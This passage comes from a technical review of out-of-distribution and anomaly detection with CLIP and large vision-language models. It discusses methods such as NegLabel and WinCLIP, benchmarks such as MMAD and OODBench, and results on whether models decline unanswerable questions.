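The cat and the dog now both count in the photo's favour. Li, Lu and colleagues consider a similar remedy, training a classifier with an extra class for everything else. They found that it works only if the examples in that class resemble the OOD inputs that appear later. With keyboards and porcupines as ID classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, the network could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. NegLabel's drop in performance from far OOD to ImageNet-X fits this pattern.

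A better version of MCM could still be useful, but it would have to do more than measure how much better one class name matches the image than the others do. In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to improve what the image is compared with. CLIP detectors represent each class by the text embedding of its name, but CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap.

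Hu and colleagues prove that, under a standard classification loss, the best embedding to represent a class is a combination of image embeddings. If a text embedding has length 1 and the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the images has length a, its squared distance from the best embedding is at least 2(1 − a). But if the images span the whole embedding space, a is 1 and the bound is zero. A large and varied set of images could well do this, since CLIP embeddings have only a few hundred dimensions. The theorem therefore gives only limited support for their claim that better prompts can't close the gap.

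Their method starts from the text embeddings and adjusts them as unlabelled test images arrive. It updates the ID class embeddings when an image's NegLabel score is high, updates the OOD embeddings when the score is low, and ignores images with scores in between. With ImageNet as ID, it reached an average AUROC of 97.75% on four far-OOD datasets, 1.09 points above AdaNeg, an earlier method that also learns from test images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it accepted 12.79% of OOD images, compared with about 18.9% for AdaNeg.

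This is clear progress on far OOD, where scores were already high. It is only partly what Miyai and colleagues asked for, because the main version starts from NegLabel's negative words. It also needs a stream of test images to learn from. NegLabel's scores determine which embeddings to update, so its high-confidence mistakes can affect the updates.

### Open-vocabulary and object-level detection

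With CLIP, a user can add a class by typing its name, but a few-shot detector may have trained on images of only some of the classes. Open-vocabulary OOD detection tests whether the detector still works on the others. In the original setting, researchers train the detector on images from a small subset of the ID classes and then test it with the names of all the ID classes.

In the 2024 version, Miyai and colleagues object that this mixes trained and untrained classes, so a good average can hide poor results on the untrained ones. They therefore define zero-shot open-vocabulary detection, where none of the test's ID classes appear in training. For example, someone might train the prompts on animals and then test whether the detector accepts cars and buses and rejects motorcycles. They recommend keeping the training and test classes far apart in meaning, because training on wolves helps a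 detector a lot with dogs. The 2025 version leaves out this definition too, but it still lists open-vocabulary detection as an open problem and notes that anomaly detection researchers have explored it much more.

Object-level detection means finding the OOD objects in an image instead of rejecting the whole image. Miyai and colleagues call it "unexplored" for VLMs and suggest using the model SAM to outline each object, then MCM to score it.

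"Unexplored" is too strong, given the tests that Miller and colleagues ran on seven object detectors. They called the task open set recognition, which Miyai and colleagues count as OOD detection. The survey's claim is easier to defend if it means that nobody had proposed a solution based on VLMs, since Miller and colleagues only measured the problem. Combining SAM with MCM would also leave MCM's weaknesses in place, since MCM could still mistake a fox for a dog even if SAM outlined it accurately.

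Two smaller items on the list concern few-shot methods. Miyai and colleagues want OOD researchers to build on prompt-learning methods newer than CoOp and to develop few-shot detectors that need no training. They knew of one such detector in 2024 and cite two in the 2025 version.

### How the rival survey's list differs

Li, Zhang and colleagues agree that researchers should test CLIP detectors on more specialised images, and suggest pathology slides and satellite photographs. The near-chance results on FMoW support this recommendation.

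Miyai and colleagues think it doesn't matter whether CLIP saw an OOD class during pretraining. Li, Zhang and colleagues disagree. They call such exposure "information leakage" and worry that it inflates scores, because a method with "no" prompts might recognise a test class from pretraining instead of inferring that it is unfamiliar.

A detector can already know what keys look like if the aim is just to reject keys on a conveyor belt. The worry about prior exposure is justified when someone uses a score on everyday photographs to predict performance on unusual ones. Prior exposure doesn't guarantee a good score either, since CLIP has very likely seen most of the classes in ImageNet-X.

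The rest of their list has little in common with the survey's. They call for research on datasets where some ID classes have very few images, on systems that keep learning new classes, and on the theory of the modality gap, which Hu and colleagues have since taken up. They also want detectors for photographs that contain both ID and OOD objects, which is close to the object-level problem.

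## Anomaly detection and unanswerable questions in larger models

Miyai and colleagues leave the definition of anomaly detection unchanged because an anomaly is a departure from a normal state that someone defines in advance. If a manufacturer decides that its screws must have no scratches, a scratched screw is a defect whether CLIP's training data contained thousands of scratched screws or none. The training data affect only how easily a detector finds the scratch.

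### Describing defects in words

An inspection camera usually sees only one kind of product, so a user can describe in a few words what to reject. The simplest detector gives CLIP two texts, "normal screw" and "anomalous screw", and checks which better matches the photograph. This works better than using the "normal" text alone, and all the representative methods Miyai and colleagues list use some text for defects. For OOD detection, they rule out simple hand-written descriptions of what to reject, even when these raise benchmark scores, because a real OOD image could show anything.

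WinCLIP (2023) is the usual baseline. It combines many hand-written descriptions of normal and damaged objects and compares them with both the whole image and small windows of it. The windows that best match the "damaged" descriptions show where the defect is.

WinCLIP can't find some defects, such as a metal nut lying upside down, which MVTec-AD counts as an anomaly. The nut is intact, so the prompt "damaged metal nut" doesn't distinguish it from a nut lying the right way up. The user could write "upside-down metal nut", but only after learning that this defect occurs, and the prompt would work only if CLIP had learned which side belongs on top.

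An extended version, WinCLIP+, solves this with a few photographs of normal nuts. It finds the stored photograph most similar to the new one and bases the anomaly score on that similarity. If a correctly placed nut has a similarity of 0.97 to its closest stored photograph and a flipped one has 0.85, the flipped nut gets the higher anomaly score without anyone having to describe the defect.

Most later methods add training, for two reasons. CLIP learned mainly to recognise what an object is, whereas a defect is a state of the object and may cover only a tiny part of the image. Hand-written descriptions also take time to write and miss defects that nobody thought of. AnomalyCLIP, for example, learns general prompts for "normal" and "abnormal" that apply to any object. Researchers typically train such a method on the test images of one dataset, such as MVTec-AD, and evaluate it on another, such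 as VisA, which covers 12 kinds of object, including circuit boards. This still counts as zero-shot, although the method has been trained on many labelled defects.

### From a score to a spoken verdict

Large vision-language models (LVLMs) such as GPT-4V output text instead of a score. An inspector can ask whether a part is defective and get a yes or no, perhaps with a description of the damage and its likely effect.

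This removes the need for a threshold, but it also removes a useful control. A manufacturer of brake parts might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a crack. It can set the threshold accordingly if the model gives a score, but not if the model only answers "yes" or "no".

Verbal answers are also harder to grade. The developers of AnomalyGPT, an early LVLM for inspection, asked the model whether an image contained an anomaly and looked for "yes" or "no" in the reply. Miyai and colleagues point out that a correct "yes" counted even if the explanation after it was wrong. They also report that GPT-4V "excels" at anomaly detection with one reference image or none, but the study they cite gave examples without scores.

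The 2025 version of the survey still describes the field as having "no unified benchmarks", although its count of published papers includes one. For *MMAD*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 8,366 images from four inspection datasets, covering 38 kinds of product and 244 types of defect. GPT-4V wrote questions about the images, with the defects outlined in red, and 26 people spent over 200 hours removing bad questions. This left 39,672 multiple-choice questions on seven tasks, from naming the product to judging how serious a defect is. By default, the model being tested also gets one randomly chosen normal image for comparison.

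The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of the tasks, and the average over all seven.

| | Is there a defect? | Type of defect | Location of defect | Type of product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Human experts | 95.2 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| Other people | 86.9 | 66.3 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 95.0 | 74.9 |
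| InternVL2-76B | 68.3 | 54.2 | 56.7 | 86.4 | 70.8 |
| AnomalyGPT | 65.6 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 29.8 | 36.5 |

GPT-4o's average is close to that of untrained people, but mostly because it is so good at naming products. On the question that matters most to a factory, whether there is a defect at all, it was much nearer to guessing than to the experts. (The human figures are rough, since eight people answered a sample of only 177 questions.)

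The models also made little use of reference images, which would be a problem for the upside-down nut. Jiang and colleagues tested eight models with and without the most similar normal image. Adding the image lowered the average score slightly for five models and raised it by less than two points for the other three. Adding the output of specialised detectors made one model worse at deciding whether a part was defective, partly because those detectors also highlight regions on good parts.

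Newer models do better. According to *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026), Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averages 84.4% on the MMAD questions based on MVTec-AD and 74.2% on those based on VisA. These averages cover five tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 74.9%. The same paper introduces a method that benefits from a reference image, averaging 84.7% on the VisA questions with one and 75.1% without. Training on MMAD also helps. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that beat much larger general-purpose models after training on a fifth of the benchmark.

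MMAD has become a common test, and *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses it to compare models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main weakness is its multiple-choice format. *RobustMAD* (2026) objects that real inspectors ask open-ended questions.

### Questions with no valid answer

Miyai and colleagues make a bolder claim about OOD detection, writing that in the era of LVLMs it "has evolved" into unsolvable problem detection, which tests whether a model declines to answer a question that has no valid answer. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced this task in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. All ten of them also co-wrote the survey, so they are naming their own task as the field's successor.

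The task has three types, which a photo of a screw can illustrate:

- **The correct answer is missing.** The question is "Which part is this?" and the options are "nut" and "washer".
- **All the options are irrelevant.** The question is the same, but the options are "Monday", "Thursday" and "Sunday".
- **The question does not fit the image.** The question is "What breed is this dog?" and the options are three breeds.

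Miyai and colleagues built their benchmark from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. They made three types of unanswerable question by deleting the correct option (820 questions), swapping in options from other questions (919), and pairing questions with random images (356). They then removed by hand any question that still had a reasonable answer. The model has to pass each question several times with the options in different orders. If the correct option was deleted, the model also passes by naming the missing answer.

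A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so each one has a solvable partner. The main measure, dual accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. Suppose a model faces four pairs:

| Pair | Solvable question | Unsolvable question | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Answers anyway | No |
| 2 | Correct | Declines | Yes |
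| 3 | Correct | Declines | Yes |
| 4 | Wrong | Declines | No |

The model correctly answers 75% of the solvable questions and correctly refuses 75% of the unsolvable ones, but its dual accuracy is 50%. A model that always refuses has a dual accuracy of 0%, as does one that never refuses.

The first results, from March 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, got about 70% of ordinary questions right, but its dual accuracy was 0.6% when the correct answer was missing and 0% when the question did not fit the image. GPT-4V scored 49.0% and 62.4%, respectively. Adding a "None of the above" option raised LLaVA-1.5's score for missing answers to 38.8% but lowered the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score from 53.2% to 29.9%. Questions with missing answers remained the hardest type even after models were trained on examples of unsolvable questions.

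### Do newer models decline?

In 2026, leading models still often answered questions they should have declined. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made about half of a set of exam-style questions unanswerable, for instance by masking part of a diagram or adding contradictory information. They tested a standard prompt that allowed the model to decline, a stronger prompt that stated consequences for wrong answers, and a setup in which a second copy of the model checked the first one's answer and could replace it with "I don't know". The table gives results on 553 science, engineering and medical questions.

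| Model | Setup | Correct on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stronger prompt | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard prompt, with checker | 38.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | Standard prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | Stronger prompt | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 | Standard prompt, with checker | 53.6% | 61.7% |

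The stronger prompt helped a lot and only slightly reduced Claude's accuracy, so the models could recognise many of these questions but did not decline them by default. The checker caught more of them, but it also rejected many good answers. These questions are subtler than one about a dog in a photo of a screw. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models tend to decline when evidence is absent, but try to make sense of damaged or contradictory evidence. Models newer than these two may do better.

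*MMOOC* (2026) reports that models differ widely in how well they decline unanswerable questions in their own words, and that the best models do well on some kinds of question. Some of those questions contain wording that suggests they are unanswerable, so part of this success may have little to do with the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) argues that offering an "unanswerable" option tests whether a model can judge a question when prompted, but not whether it would decline unprompted. This objection applies to the 2024 "None of the above" results but not to the main results, because the prompts for those gave no hint that declining was possible.

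Questions whose options leave out the correct answer are still hard. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for internal features of an older LLaVA model that are active when it correctly declines to answer, and others active when it correctly answers. They strengthened the first group and weakened the second while the model processed a question. This helped most when the question did not fit the image or the options did not fit the question. It helped less when only the correct answer was missing, where rejecting low-confidence answers remained competitive. The three types of unanswerable question may therefore need different remedies.

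### Has OOD detection really evolved?

Missing-answer questions have a lot in common with OOD detection. Suppose someone shows an LVLM a photo of a key, asks which part it is, and offers "screw", "nut" and "washer". The correct answer is missing, and the key is also OOD under the survey's definition because it fits none of the names. Miller and colleagues tested CLIP by removing each image's true name from its list, which is much like deleting the correct option from a question. Missing answers may be so hard to detect because the remaining options are often plausible, like the similar classes in hard OOD detection. Dual accuracy keeps OOD detection's requirement that a system reject unknown inputs while still handling known ones.

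The comparison doesn't hold for questions that don't fit the image. If someone asks about a dog's breed and the photo shows a screw, the problem is the pairing, since the photo contains no new class and would be fine with a different question. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge this in the benchmark paper, where they base the task on mismatches between image, question and options "rather than the previous notion of distribution". They also call the task an "extension" of OOD detection, which is more accurate than "evolved" because it doesn't imply that the original task has ended.

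Researchers are still working on the original task, sometimes with LVLMs. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an LVLM to suggest what an OOD detector might have to reject. For near OOD, they give the model ID images and text and ask for likely outliers. For far OOD, they collect suggestions in text, then generate pictures of them and use both the text and the pictures to refine the suggestions. They report significant improvements on datasets such as Food-101, a collection of food photographs. Others still use CLIP alone, and *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) proposes a detector that uses only ID data and no OOD prompts.

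### A rival definition for larger models

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, disagree with defining OOD by categories at all. They call such definitions "inadequate" for models trained on open-ended image and text data, because nobody can list the categories those models have learned. Instead, they count an object in a photo as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject or has an unusual form. They reason that training teaches a model mostly about the main subjects of photos in their typical forms.

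The criticism is strong against the older definition based on training data, but weaker against the survey's definition, which needs only the names a user supplies. But someone who asks an LVLM "What is in this picture?" supplies no names, so the survey's definition cannot be applied.

To find OOD objects, Lin and colleagues took labelled photos from four datasets, two of them made for self-driving cars. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each photo x matched the name c of each object in it. An object became a candidate if its score S(x, c) was below 0.05, or if another name scored higher:

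Δ(x, c) = S(x, c) − max S(x, c′) < 0, where c′ is any other name

Objects that both models flagged went into a hard set, and objects that only one flagged went into a simple set. People then checked a sample. Suppose a street photo shows a bus, a cyclist and a handbag, with scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.02. The handbag fails both tests. Taken literally, the second test also flags the cyclist, because only one name per photo can have the highest score. The method can therefore label ordinary objects as OOD.

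The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 22,000 of them simple and 18,000 hard. Each object appears in two questions with opposite answers, "Does this image contain a handbag?" and "Does this image not contain a handbag?", so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

Ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, scored 85% to 93% on ordinary items, 63% to 73% on simple out-of-distribution (OOD) items and 58% to 69% on hard OOD items. GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 73.4% and then 65.1%. Every model except Qwen2.5-VL did worse on the hard set than on the simple one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on hard items from 63.5% to 73.5%, but cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items by almost 14 points.

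How the items were chosen probably explains some of the drop. CLIP is likely to give low scores to objects that are tiny or half hidden, which are hard to spot even for a model that usually recognizes that kind of object. Some of the tested models also use CLIP's image encoder, so they may miss the same objects.

OODBench also differs from OOD detection in that a model should say a half-hidden handbag is there rather than reject it. The benchmark is closer to the part of full-spectrum detection that deals with familiar classes whose appearance has changed.
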